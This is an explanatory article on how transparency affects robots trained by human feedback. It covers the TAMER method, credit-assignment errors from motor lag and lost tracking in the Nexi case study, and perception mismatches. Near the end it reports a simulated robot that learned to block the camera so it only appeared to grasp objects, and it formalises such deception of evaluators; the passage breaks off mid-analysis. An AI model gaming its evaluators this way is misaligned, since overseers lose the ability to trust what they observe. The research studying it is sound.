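# Transparency when a physical robot learns from human feedback

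## How does a robot learn from human feedback, and what must the trainer know?

A robot can learn a task from a person who watches it work and signals approval or disapproval. This person, called the trainer, does not need to write a program or be good at the task, and can give feedback with just two buttons, one for good and one for bad. Over many presses, the robot learns to favour the actions the trainer approved. Engineers tried this method on robot dogs in the early 2000s and have since applied it to game characters, wheeled robots, mechanical arms and humanoids.

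Learning from human feedback works only if the trainer and the robot agree on what the robot just did and in what situation. In a computer game, this agreement takes almost no effort. With a physical robot, the two can easily disagree, because motors lag behind commands, cameras lose sight of objects, and nothing on the outside of the robot shows what it has learned. Transparency is the degree to which the trainer can tell what the robot perceives, is doing, is about to do and has learned. When transparency is low, even careful and honest feedback can teach the robot the wrong lesson.

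### A robot that clears the table

A robot's state is its software's summary of the current situation. For a robot arm that clears a kitchen table after dinner, the state might include what the nearest object is, whether it is empty, and how far it is from the gripper. This summary may not match what is actually in the kitchen. For example, if the robot misclassifies a full glass as empty from its camera image, the state will list the glass as empty.

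In each state, the robot picks one of four actions: reach, grip, carry to the sink, or wait. The state and the chosen action form a state-action pair, and the rule for choosing an action in each state is the policy. The trainer sits nearby with a remote control that has one button for +1 and another for −1. The number sent is the human reward. The robot uses the rewards so far to build a reward model, which predicts how much human reward an action will receive in a given state.

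### How TAMER works

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, turned these parts into a method, TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. They suppose that the trainer's judgement amounts to a function R(s, a), the reward the person would give for action a in state s. The robot has no access to R, so it learns an estimate, R̂(s, a). At every time step the software runs through the same loop:

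1. It reads the human reward h that has arrived since the last step. If there is none it learns nothing, because a silent trainer may be satisfied, distracted or out of the room.
2. If there is a reward, it works out which recent state-action pairs the reward was about. This is credit assignment.
3. It compares h with the model's prediction for those pairs and adjusts the model to shrink the error.
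4. It reads the new state, computes R̂(s, a) for every available action, and takes the action with the highest value.

Credit assignment is needed because people are slow. When a step lasts several seconds, a press of the button plainly refers to that step. When the robot takes several steps a second, it could refer to any of them. Knox and Stone treat the trainer's delay as random, with a probability density f. A step that began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it receives the credit

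cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ,

which is the probability that the trainer meant that step. The credits add up to 1. The density is zero below 0.2 seconds, since nobody reacts faster than that. In one experiment Knox and Stone spread it evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, preferred a lopsided curve, a gamma distribution, which roughly matches the reaction times of people searching a display for an item.

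Suppose the arm switches from reaching to gripping, and 0.3 seconds later the trainer in the kitchen presses +1. With the even spread from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, a quarter of the density falls on gripping, so gripping gets a credit of 0.25 and reaching gets the remaining 0.75.

What remains is supervised learning, the ordinary business of fitting a model to labelled examples. In Knox and Stone's linear version, each pair has a list of numerical features φ(s, a), and the prediction is a weighted sum of them. The software blends the features of the recent pairs in proportion to their credits, x = Σ cᵢ φ(sᵢ, aᵢ), and then updates the weights w with a small step size α:

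w ← w + α (h − w · x) x.

In 2013, Knox, Stone and Breazeal ran a later version on a physical robot (*Training a Robot via Human Feedback*). This version makes each pair a separate training example, labeled with its share of the reward. In both versions, R̂ only has to rank the actions in each state as the trainer would, not reproduce the trainer's numbers.

TAMER maximises only the next reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Ordinary learners need this sum because their rewards are often sparse. In checkers, the only reward may come at the end of the game, and the learner must work out which of forty moves deserved it. A human trainer can judge a move much sooner. Someone who knows checkers will frown at a bad move long before it loses a piece,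 and someone who knows kitchens will press −1 when the gripper closes on the rim of a full glass, before anything spills. Because the reward already reflects the trainer's view of the consequences, TAMER sets γ to 0.

Knox, Stone and Breazeal acknowledge that, with this shortcut, the trainer must convey the right action in each kind of situation and cannot simply reward a clean table at the end. The method also relies on the trainer for exploration. A robot that always takes the action with the highest prediction will try something new only when punishment has lowered that prediction below the prediction for another action. This works as long as the trainer recognises a bad action on sight.

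The early results were good. In the video game Tetris, nine people trained TAMER agents that cleared an average of about 66 lines a game by the third game, when most competing programs had barely begun to learn. Some of those programs went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In a second task, driving a simulated car up a hill, four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as fifteen with one. But all the trainers watched a screen that showed the state and the action, so they had little chance to misread either. Later researchers extended TAMER to camera images, and some now treat feedback as a comment on the robot's current policy instead of a fixed score for an action, according to the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

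### Other things a person can give a robot

*Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, describes several kinds of teaching signal, including evaluation (approval and disapproval), demonstration, correction and ranking.

In a demonstration, the person performs the task, perhaps by guiding the robot's arm by hand from the table to the sink. This gives the robot whole sequences of correct actions, but the person must be able to produce them. In a correction, the person sees the robot make a mistake and then indicates what it should have done, such as gripping lower or slowing down. A correction carries more information than a score of −1, but the person must identify what went wrong. An intervention is a correction made during the task. For example, the person takes the controls, steers the arm away from a glass, and may then hand control back. The robot learns from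 the episode.

People most often rank behaviours by giving a preference between two of them. For example, the arm carries a glass to the sink in two ways, and the person picks the better one. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* that people find it hard to score robot behaviour consistently on an absolute scale, and comparisons avoid that difficulty. Comparisons work less well when both options are bad or nearly alike.

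Evaluation requires the least from the trainer but also gives the robot the least information, since a score of −1 rules out one action without indicating a better one. However, it has an advantage over demonstration for transparency, because the robot shows its learned behaviour throughout training and the trainer sees the situations in which the current policy goes wrong.

### Training physical robots in 2025 and 2026

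People still use buttons and rating scales to train robots. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, screened 199 publications on robots that learn from people and kept 20 that involved real participants and measured effects on both the human and the robot. Seven of the 20 used binary or scalar ratings, and seven used preferences. Ten were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. They also ran a virtual reality experiment on how a mobile robot should move around people. Feedback tracked participants' sense of safety better when they chose when to give it than when the system asked for it. The two kinds of feedback came from separate groups, and the difference in how well they tracked safety suggests that the timing of feedback affects its quality.

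Much recent work on manipulation relies on interventions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, trained a robot arm on five tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap and pushing a plug into a socket. Each task began with 20 human demonstrations. The arm then practised by itself while a person with a hand controller stood ready to nudge it briefly or take over until the task was done. The arm reached 90% success without help after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, and its final success rates ranged from 91.7% to 100%. Three other methods, starting from the same demonstrations, ended with rates between 0% and 86.7%. These final rates come from 60 trials of each finished policy, not from repeated training runs, so they don't show how much results vary between runs.

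Luo and colleagues also treat an intervention as a sign that the person disapproves of what the robot was just doing. Their software penalises up to ten of the robot's actions immediately before each intervention, or about one second of movement at ten commands a second. This addresses the same credit assignment problem as TAMER, but with a fixed window instead of a delay curve. If the person notices the fault late, the window may contain the wrong actions.

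Interventions on humanoids are clumsier. In *ROVE* (2026), a project of XPENG Robotics and three universities, a supervisor pauses the humanoid when it seems about to fail. An operator in a headset and motion-capture gear then matches the robot's posture as closely as possible and takes over its body and hands. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back at this point, partly because they can't feel force or touch through the robot. A method that copied the interventions as if they were expert work did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations. *ROVE* separated the operator's fumbling from the recovery and taught the robot to favour the actions that made progress. Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster.

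Constant supervision is expensive, so engineers are trying to reduce it. In *UniIntervene* (2026), a second model detects when the robot has stopped making progress and steers it back, which cut human interventions by 57%. Other methods learn more from the supervision they get. *Training in Deployment* (2026) describes MILE, which learns from periods when the person doesn't intervene as well as from takeovers, whereas TAMER ignores periods without feedback. A system that treats silence as approval needs more transparency, because it can count a fault the supervisor missed as approved behaviour.

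### What the trainer may fail to know

All feedback depends on what the trainer thinks is happening. The trainer can be wrong or uninformed about four things, and each problem harms the feedback in a different way.

The trainer must know what the robot perceives. If the arm tips a full glass on the way to the sink and the trainer presses −1, but the software has classed the glass as empty, it applies the −1 to carrying empty glasses and learns nothing about full ones. Knox, Stone and Breazeal describe such cases as mismatches between the state-action pair the robot registers and the one the trainer believes is occurring. They met the problem when their robot Nexi lost track of the object its trainer was moving.

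**The trainer must know what the robot is doing now.** Suppose the arm's fingers begin to close 0.4 seconds after the software has switched from reaching to gripping. The trainer, pleased with the reach, presses +1 0.3 seconds after the fingers visibly start to close, as in the earlier example. By the software's clock, gripping began 0.7 seconds before the press. The whole span from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the press now falls on gripping, so gripping gets all the credit and the reach gets none. Because the lag shifts credit in the same direction every time, it does not average out over many presses as an occasional mistaken press would.

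**What the robot will do next.** People give feedback on what they expect a robot to do as well as on what it has done. Knox, Fasel and Stone give the example of an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake, objecting to what the dog is about to do. In an earlier study with a simulated kitchen, 15 of 18 trainers rewarded objects that the agent had not yet touched, apparently to encourage it to use them. TAMER does not account for such signals. If the table-clearing arm sets down a plate correctly and then swings towards a full glass, a −1 meant to stop the swing may be credited to placing the plate. A trainer who cannot predict the arm's next action can object only after the glass has spilled.

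**What the robot has learned, and where it is unsure.** After watching the arm clear cups without a fault, the trainer may stop giving feedback. But if the arm has never encountered a wine glass, its prediction for one is little better than a guess. Habibian and colleagues describe the problem as a gap between what the robot has learned and what the person thinks it has learned. Trainers can also underestimate the robot. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, point to a study in which people who saw no sign of the robot's progress kept giving redundant demonstrations. Knox, Fasel and Stone conjecture that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves. If so, a mistaken idea of the robot's progress also changes the reward the trainer gives.

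### Transparency, legibility and explanation

Researchers in this field have long observed that a learner's transparency affects how people teach it. From studies with a robot and a computer game, Thomaz, Breazeal and colleagues concluded in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006) that transparency can change the kind of instruction people give, and that learning improves as a result. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) notes that the term has no common definition, though recent accounts tend to cover what a robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. The engineering standard IEEE P7001, as quoted in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021), describes transparency as the transfer of honest, relevant information to a stakeholder in a form meaningful to that person.

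Many of these definitions are meant for an operator who must decide whether to rely on a machine. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model is typical. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes its three levels: the robot's present state, goals and plans; its reasoning; and its projections, including their uncertainty and the chance of failure. A trainer needs much of this information too, but also needs to know what the robot has learned so far, which the model doesn't treat as a separate level. Perception also deserves separate mention, and *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (2024) counts it among the components of transparency.

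Legibility is narrower than transparency. It describes how quickly and correctly an observer can infer the robot's goal from the way it moves. An arm that curves early towards the glass and away from the plate is legible. Its motion helps the trainer predict what the robot will do next, but doesn't show that the camera has misread the glass.

*Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) distinguishes explainability from transparency. Explainability covers why a robot behaves as it does, along with what it does and how, while transparency is mostly about the what and the how, from which a person can often infer the why. A trainer who gives feedback with a button also needs this information in time. If the screen shows "I classed the glass as empty" ten seconds after the spill, the message may well improve the trainer's mental model, the set of beliefs about what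 the robot knows and how it will behave. But it arrives too late to affect the −1, which the software has already credited to the wrong state.

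## What did the trainer of the robot Nexi fail to see, and what fixed it?

In their 2013 case study, Knox and colleagues used TAMER to train Nexi, a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Some training sessions failed, and nearly all the failures came from mismatches between what the trainer saw and what the software was using. Two mismatches stood out. When the software commanded a new action, Nexi's movement lagged behind the command. And when an object that the trainer was moving around the floor left the range of the tracking cameras, the software kept using the object's last known position.

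Knox and colleagues counted only two comparable projects that had used a physical robot before. In one, the robot also learned from demonstrations, simulated practice and a programmed reward. In the other, the trainer followed a fixed rule about when to reward or punish. Nexi was the first robot to learn from freely given approval and disapproval alone, and the work won the best paper award at the International Conference on Social Robotics in Bristol.

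### The robot, the artifact and the remote

Nexi is capable of social expression, but in this study it only drove across the floor. Its base has two powered wheels and an unpowered third wheel for stability. The trainer moved an object called the "training artifact" around near the robot, and Nexi learned how to respond to it. The only trainer was Knox, who developed TAMER as a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, according to MIT Media Lab's *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement*.

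A Vicon motion-capture system used infrared cameras to measure the positions and orientations of Nexi and the artifact in three dimensions. The software also used wheel encoders, which measure how far the wheels have turned, to estimate Nexi's position, but it tracked the artifact with the cameras alone.

The software used these measurements to compute the distance from Nexi to the artifact in metres and the angle to the artifact relative to the direction Nexi was facing. Those two features were the entire state. In each state, Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still.

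Knox gave feedback with a presentation remote. One button sent +1 and another sent −1. A third switched learning on and off. With learning off, Nexi kept acting on what it had already learned. A fourth button switched learning off and made the robot stay still, which Knox could use if it was about to hit something.

*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2012) had described a prototype of this set-up a year earlier. The prototype tracked the trainer's body instead of an artifact, could also drive backward, and spoke the name of its next planned action aloud. On the physical robot it learned only two simple behaviours, facing the trainer and keeping a set distance along a line, each of which needed just one feature. It learned to follow or avoid a person only in simulation, where one recording shows it being trained to follow, from start to finish,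 in less than five minutes. On the real floor, a bad action wasted more time than the action itself took, because Nexi then had to get back to where it had been. A movable artifact eases this problem, since the trainer can restore an earlier situation by hand.

With the artifact, Knox taught Nexi five behaviours:

- Go to: Nexi turns to face the artifact, drives up to it and stops with little space between them.
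- Keep conversational distance: Nexi approaches the artifact but stops about two feet away, roughly as far apart as two people stand when they talk.
- Look away: Nexi turns until it faces away from the artifact, and never moves forward.
- Toy tantrum: Nexi stays still while the artifact is near its front, as if it had its toy. Otherwise it turns from side to side, as if in a tantrum to get the toy back.
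- Magnetic control: the artifact repels Nexi from behind, like a magnet. If the artifact is near the centre of its back, Nexi moves forward. If the artifact is behind its left shoulder, Nexi turns right, and the other way round. If the artifact is not near its back, Nexi stays still.

The software was the same for all five behaviours, and only the trainer's feedback and handling of the artifact differed. When the artifact is directly behind Nexi, for example, the robot should turn in "go to", stay still in "look away", and drive forward in "magnetic control". Nothing in the program specifies which response is correct, so the trainer has to teach it entirely through button presses.

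Trainers also have to give feedback on each action. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, describe this as micromanaging the agent. It works only if each button press is applied to the right turn or roll forward.

### Why the robot moved late

At the start of each step, Nexi's software read the state, chose an action and sent the command to the wheels. The target speeds were 7.5 centimetres a second for driving and 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, a second for turning. The wheels needed time to reach a new speed, so whenever the action changed, there was a delay between the software starting the new action and the trainer being able to see it. There was no such delay when the software chose the same action twice in a row.

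The credit rule used the software's clock and spread the credit from each press evenly over the period from 0.8 to 0.2 seconds before the press. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) used a window of 0.4 to 0.15 seconds in a later online experiment with a simulated robot in a maze-like grid. Both windows account for the person's delay but not the robot's.

A simplified example shows the problem. It assumes a half-second lag, since Knox and colleagues give no measurement, and leaves out two minor settings of their credit rule. Suppose Nexi is rolling forward and the trainer wants it to turn left. At 1.5 seconds the forward step ends and the software correctly commands a left turn, but the robot keeps rolling forward until 2.0 seconds. The trainer, who sees only the rolling, presses −1 at 2.2 seconds.

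The credited window runs from 2.2 − 0.8 = 1.4 seconds to 2.2 − 0.2 = 2.0 seconds. Nexi was visibly rolling forward for all of it, so the trainer's timing is perfect. But by the software's clock, the forward step takes up only the first tenth of a second of the window:

credit for moving forward = (1.5 − 1.4) / 0.6 = 1/6

credit for turning left = (2.0 − 1.5) / 0.6 = 5/6

The turn that the trainer was waiting for therefore receives five sixths of the punishment, and the rolling receives only −1/6. The shorter window from the grid experiment would run from 1.8 to 2.05 seconds and assign the entire punishment to the turn.

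When Knox and Stone introduced the credit rule in 2009, they knew that its assumption that each press targets a single state-action pair would sometimes be wrong. They expected little harm, because the rule spreads credit over several recent events. But the spreading helps very little when there is a lag, because only one sixth of the punishment reaches the action that deserved it.

The trainer can partly correct the error by praising the turn once it becomes visible. A +1 at 3.0 seconds applies to the period from 2.2 to 2.8 seconds, all of which belongs to the turn. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) explains that the label for a step combines all the rewards credited to it. If the shares add up, the turn's label is 1 − 5/6 = 1/6, only a sixth of what it should be, even though the trainer has explicitly approved of the turn.

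### What one wrong label does to the robot

Nexi's reward model used a nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts the reward for an action from the most similar situations in which the robot has already tried it. To predict the reward for turning left, for example, the software goes through these steps:

1. It collects all earlier examples of turning left. Each action has its own set, so a label on a left turn has no effect on right turns.
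2. It sets k, the number of examples to consult, to the square root of the size of that set, rounded down. With one to three examples k is 1, with four to eight it is 2, and with nine to fifteen it is 3.
3. It finds the k examples whose states lie closest to the present one. It first rescales distance and angle so that each runs from 0 to 1 over the values seen in training, and then measures the straight-line distance d between the states.
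4. It multiplies each example's label h by a factor that shrinks with d, and averages the results.

In symbols, the prediction is

R̂(s, a) = (1/k) Σ hᵢ · max(1 − dᵢ/2, 1/(1 + 5dᵢ)).

Two parts of this rule are meant to reduce the effect of bad labels. The number k grows with experience so that no single example counts for too much, which limits erratic behaviour after mistaken feedback. The shrinking factor pulls predictions towards zero, so one or a few strongly negative rewards early on are less likely to make Nexi avoid an action entirely.

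Now put the mislabelled turn into the rule. Suppose Nexi has turned left about ten times, so k is 3, and the three nearest examples all lie at a distance of 0.2. The factor is then the larger of 0.9 and 0.5, which is 0.9. If the trainer approved all three turns and the labels are right, the prediction is

0.9 × (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.9.

If one of the three is the turn from the example, with its label of −5/6, the prediction is

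0.9 × (1 + 1 − 5/6) / 3 = 0.35.

Whether this matters depends on the predictions for the other actions. If the model predicts 0.5 for moving forward in the same state, a single bad label is enough to make Nexi move forward instead of turning. With two bad labels among the three, the prediction for turning falls to −0.2, below the starting value of 0 for actions Nexi has never tried.

The danger is greatest at the start of training. If the mislabelled turn is the only left turn so far, k is 1 and the prediction at a distance of 0.2 is −0.75. The shrinking factor only partly offsets this, because d can be at most about 1.41 within the range of situations seen so far, and there the factor is still 0.29. Even in the least similar situation, one bad label gives left turns a prediction of about −0.24, which is still below the prediction for every untried action. Nexi will not turn left again until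 punishment has pushed the predictions for all the alternatives even lower.

Misplaced praise is easier to undo than misplaced punishment. If a wrong +1 makes Nexi repeat a bad action, the trainer can see the action and punish it, but if a wrong −1 makes Nexi stop taking a good action, the trainer has nothing to approve. People tend to err toward praise. Knox and Stone reviewed the records of 46 people who had trained simulated TAMER agents and found that 45 had given more positive than negative reward in total, while one had given equal amounts.

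### Longer steps and fewer changes of action

Knox and colleagues changed the robot's behaviour and kept the credit rule the same. They made each turn last 2.5 seconds and every other action 1.5 seconds, so that the trainer could see each action for long enough to direct feedback at it.

Longer steps help because they give the trainer more time in which a press credits the right action. With the same assumed half-second lag, the software's version of an action and the visible version overlap for the length of the step minus half a second. For all the credit to go to the action the trainer sees, the whole 0.6-second window has to fit inside that overlap. With a one-second step, the overlap is only 0.5 seconds, so no press can be entirely correct. With a 1.5-second step, the trainer has 0.4 seconds in which a press is entirely correct, and with a 2.5-second step, 1.4 seconds. A trainer who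 watches an action get under way before judging it will then usually credit the right one, even though the lag remains.

Longer time steps make control coarser and teaching slower. At full speed, Nexi turns about 21 degrees or moves forward about 11 centimetres in a single step. There are also fewer decisions to learn from. In the shortest successful session, which had 4.7 minutes of active training, Nexi can have made only about 110 to 190 decisions.

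The other remedy was to have Nexi repeat its previous action when several actions had the same predicted reward. At first every prediction was 0, so the robot picked an action at random and kept doing it until the first feedback arrived. Since the lag occurs only when the action changes, changing actions less often leaves fewer chances for a press to be credited to the wrong one. The rule helps most early on, when many predictions are still 0 and labels can do the most harm. It helps less once the predictions differ, because ties become rare.

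Neither remedy deals with a related problem, which is that the state left out the robot's current speed. It held only the distance and angle to the artifact. Because the wheels need time to speed up, Nexi travelled farther in a forward step that followed another forward step than in one that followed a turn. The trainer saw the two steps happen at different speeds, but the reward model could receive them as the same state-action pair.

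Better credit assignment might have solved the problem instead. Moving the whole window half a second earlier would fix the example above, but it would misplace credit whenever Nexi repeated an action, because then there is no lag. Treating each action as starting when the wheels respond would be more promising, and Nexi's wheel encoders could in principle detect that moment. Knox and colleagues do not report trying this.

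Timing is still a research problem for robots that learn from interventions, usually because the person intervenes late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied this in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, using simulated cars and a simulated humanoid. A supervisor who takes the wheel just before the car hits a tree shows it how to avoid trees, but not how to stay on the road. Policies that learned from late interventions did worse overall than policies that learned from prompt ones. Delays arose naturally during data collection, because the human expert sometimes failed to react in time and sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover.

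The remedy is to estimate how bad each action is by comparing stretches of driving. If one stretch ended in an intervention and another did not, the software treats the first as worse, provided that the expert was at least as tolerant of errors during the first as during the second. The expert reports how tolerant they were each time, either right after the intervention or after all the data have been collected. In simulation, this worked better than methods that ignore the delay. It relies on people knowing roughly how late they were, which is a fair assumption for a distracted driver, but someone training Nexi would not know how far the wheels were behind the software.

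### When the artifact left the cameras' range

The robot matched feedback to the wrong action because of the lag, and to the wrong situation when it lost track of the artifact. According to Knox and colleagues, sessions failed most often because the trainer didn't notice that the robot had lost track of it.

The cameras covered a limited area. When the artifact was outside it, the software kept using the artifact's last measured position. Nexi's own position stayed up to date, so the robot kept moving sensibly relative to where the artifact had been.

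Suppose the trainer is teaching "go to" and slides the artifact from one metre in front of Nexi to Nexi's left, outside the cameras' range. The software still records the artifact as straight ahead, so Nexi drives forward. The trainer sees the robot ignore the artifact and presses −1. Even if the credit rule links the −1 to the right moment and action, the software will now record that driving forward is bad when the artifact is straight ahead, even though "go to" requires it. If Nexi then happens to turn left, the trainer presses +1, and the software records that turning away from an artifact straight ahead is good.

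To the trainer, Nexi appears not to have learned, so the natural response is to give more feedback, and every additional press makes the model worse. Nexi makes four to seven decisions in ten seconds, each of which can receive a wrong label, and the nearest-neighbour rule never discards old examples. The wrong ones continue to influence Nexi's decisions until enough correct examples from similar situations outnumber them.

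In the laboratory, Knox could see the artifact on the floor, and so had no reason to suspect that Nexi's software had lost track of it. Trainers of simulated robots don't have this problem, because a simulated artifact does not move out of camera range. For a conference in March 2013, the same researchers planned to let visitors train a simulated Nexi on a large display, with the same kind of remote.

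The fix was an alarm that sounded whenever the system could not locate the artifact. This is a simple form of explicit communication, a signal that designers add to convey the robot's internal state. Sound works well because the trainer is busy watching the robot and the artifact. The alarm alerts the trainer that the software's estimate of the artifact's position has stopped changing, which the trainer could not otherwise tell. The trainer can then bring the artifact back into range, wait to press the buttons or switch learning off. A more radical solution is to let the person see only what the robot senses, as one earlier study did with people demonstrating a task.

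Even with the alarm, any labels that Nexi collects between the loss of the artifact and the trainer's reaction are still wrong. Since the system could detect the loss, it could presumably also have ignored feedback until the artifact reappeared. That would have kept the false examples out of the model, but without a signal the trainer would have kept pressing buttons that had no effect.

### How much did the fixes help?

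Knox and colleagues recorded how long each successful session took. Active training is the time with learning switched on.

| Behaviour, in the order taught | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Magnetic control | 7.3 | 16.4 |
| Toy tantrum | 4.7 | 6.9 |

Knox first taught "go to" successfully without the alarm. The trouble with the lost artifact then blocked further progress for a time. After the alarm was added, Knox taught the other four behaviours in four consecutive sessions. Together these took 27.4 minutes of active training, almost exactly as long as "go to" alone.

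The alarm may not be the only cause of this improvement, because the later sessions differed from the first in other ways too. By then Knox had half a day more practice and was using a different training strategy, which seemed to work better. "Look away" and "toy tantrum" were also easier to teach, because they never require the robot to drive forward. The fairest comparison is between "go to" and "keep conversational distance", which both consist of turning, approaching and stopping, and differ mainly in where to stop. Active training time fell from 27.3 minutes for the first to 9.5 for the second. The alarm, the strategy and the practice could each account for some of that drop, and no session changed only one of them.

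The times don't show whether the remedies for the lag worked, because there are no figures for training with shorter steps or without the rule for ties.

The order of the sessions is somewhat better evidence that the alarm helped. UT Austin's *Videos of Nexi being trained with TAMER* lists eight recordings chronologically. "Go to" succeeded first, followed by three failed attempts at "magnetic control". Then "keep conversational distance", "look away", "magnetic control" and "toy tantrum" succeeded, in that order. Since "magnetic control" failed repeatedly before the alarm and succeeded after it, the difficulty of the task cannot explain the change, but the new strategy and the extra practice still could.

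"Magnetic control" may also be the behaviour most vulnerable to lost tracking, because Nexi drives away from the artifact and the trainer has to carry it across the room after the robot. In "go to", the artifact can lie still in full view of the cameras, which could explain why that behaviour succeeded without an alarm. In the successful "magnetic control" session, though, learning was off for more than half of the 16.4 minutes, a far larger share than in any other session. The researchers do not say why.

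There is little doubt that the mismatches occurred and that they can ruin a reward model, but the size of their effect is less certain. Knox and colleagues attribute nearly all the failures to poor transparency without saying how many sessions failed or how they diagnosed each one. They were also changing the software the same day they recorded the sessions. A proper test would have several people teach the same behaviour, with the alarm on for a randomly chosen half, and count how many labels the robot collected while the artifact was missing.

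Knox, who invented TAMER, was the only trainer. He knew exactly which two features Nexi used and where the artifact's position came from, yet he still failed to notice when the cameras lost the artifact. People without that knowledge are unlikely to do better, and they would probably take longer to train the robot. MIT Media Lab presents the system as one for ordinary, non-technical users, but none took part in the case study. The alarm might help them less than it helped Knox, because it is useful only to someone who knows that Nexi is still steering by the artifact's old position and that every button press will now teach it something false.

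## How else can a trainer and a robot perceive different situations?

Nexi's software lost track of an object that its trainer could see. A robot's software can also have exact information about something that the trainer cannot see. Both mismatches put false labels in the training data, but they need different remedies because the trainer sees more than the robot in the first case and less in the second.

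### When the robot senses less than the person

In *Human and Robot Perception in Large-scale Learning from Demonstration*, Crick and colleagues (2011) had people drive a robot through a maze over the internet so that it could learn from their driving. Some drivers watched ordinary video, while others saw only the information from the robot's own perception. The drivers with the restricted view did significantly worse in the maze, yet robots trained on their driving learned faster, navigated more accurately and generalised better.

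A driver watching video can react to things the robot cannot detect. Suppose two junctions in the maze produce the same sensor readings, but the video shows an opening on the left at one and on the right at the other. The driver turns correctly both times, so the robot's data contain one state in which the correct action is "left" half the time and "right" the other half. A policy based on that state alone will fail at one of the junctions.

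Let x be the full scene and z = g(x) the part of it that the robot senses. A driver with video chooses an action a = π(x), but the robot can learn only P(a | z), which averages the driver's choices over all scenes with the same z. If the driver also sees only z, the choice becomes a = π(z), and the robot has the information it needs to copy it. The restricted driver cannot tell the junctions apart either, and has to find a habit that works at both, such as turning on the spot until the sensors register an opening. Driving this way is slower, but the robot can learn it. A driver who remembers earlier turns still has an advantage over a robot that stores only the current reading.

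The same blending affects human reward. If the trainer gives +1 for turning left at one junction and −1 for turning left at the other, a reward model that sees a single state will settle near

R̂(z, left) = ½(+1) + ½(−1) = 0.

The prediction for turning right also comes out at 0, so accurate feedback has taught the robot nothing about which way to turn.

People don't naturally divide the world into the robot's states, even when they can see everything those states include. Saunders, Otero and Nehaniv (2007), in *Issues in Human/Robot Task Structuring and Teaching*, asked four people to teach a miniature robot to keep its gripper arm raised unless a light shone on it. The robot's state consisted only of whether the arm was up or down and whether the light was on or off. All four teachers showed the robot how to lower the arm when the light came on and how to raise it when the light went off.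 None of them taught the two situations in which the arm was already in the right place.

When the teachers tested the robot under a steady light, it repeatedly lowered and raised its arm. It had no example for "arm down, light on", so its software used the closest match it found, "arm down, light off", for which the robot had been taught to raise the arm. The teachers did not see keeping the arm down as a separate action that needed teaching. Restricting their view would not have helped, since they could already see both the arm and the light. A list of the four states with the two untaught ones marked might have helped.

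### The correspondence problem

When a robot learns from demonstrations, engineers must also work out which robot states and actions a demonstration corresponds to, because the teacher's body and senses differ from the robot's. Researchers call this the correspondence problem, and learning from feedback mostly avoids it.

For example, a person who clears a wine glass from the table uses five fingers, a flexible wrist and a sense of touch. An arm with a two-fingered gripper cannot repeat those movements, so the engineers have to decide what counts as the same action. They can avoid this physical mismatch by having the teacher steer the robot remotely or move its arm by hand, because the recorded movements are then the robot's own. The difference in perception remains, as it did for the drivers in the maze.

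When a robot learns from feedback, it acts with its own body, so nobody has to translate a person's movement into the robot's. But if the trainer and the robot perceive the situation differently, the robot can still attach a reward to the wrong state-action pair. This error is hard to spot afterwards because a misplaced +1 looks like any other, whereas a badly translated demonstration may contain a movement that the arm visibly cannot make. A feedback mismatch can also come and go within a session, unlike the constant difference between a person's hand and a gripper. For example, Nexi's trainer and software agreed on the artifact's position until it left the cameras' range.

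### When the person sees less than the robot

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to put its manipulator between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping from that single angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

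Nexi's artifact left the cameras' range by accident, but in the grasping task the learning process led the robot towards the trainer's blind spot. Any behaviour that looks better than it is wins more comparisons and so becomes more common.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this effect mathematically. They assume that the learner has access to the full state, while the person compares whole episodes after seeing only part of each. An episode s has a true return G(s), the total reward the person would assign with full information. The person sees the observations O(s) and forms a belief B about which episodes could have produced them. The episode's apparent return is the average over that belief:

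G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over the possible episodes s′.

A policy's true value, J, is the average of G over the episodes it produces, and its apparent value, J_obs, is the average of G_obs over those episodes. If the same episode always produces the same observations, the usual training method, given unlimited comparisons, selects the policy with the highest J_obs.

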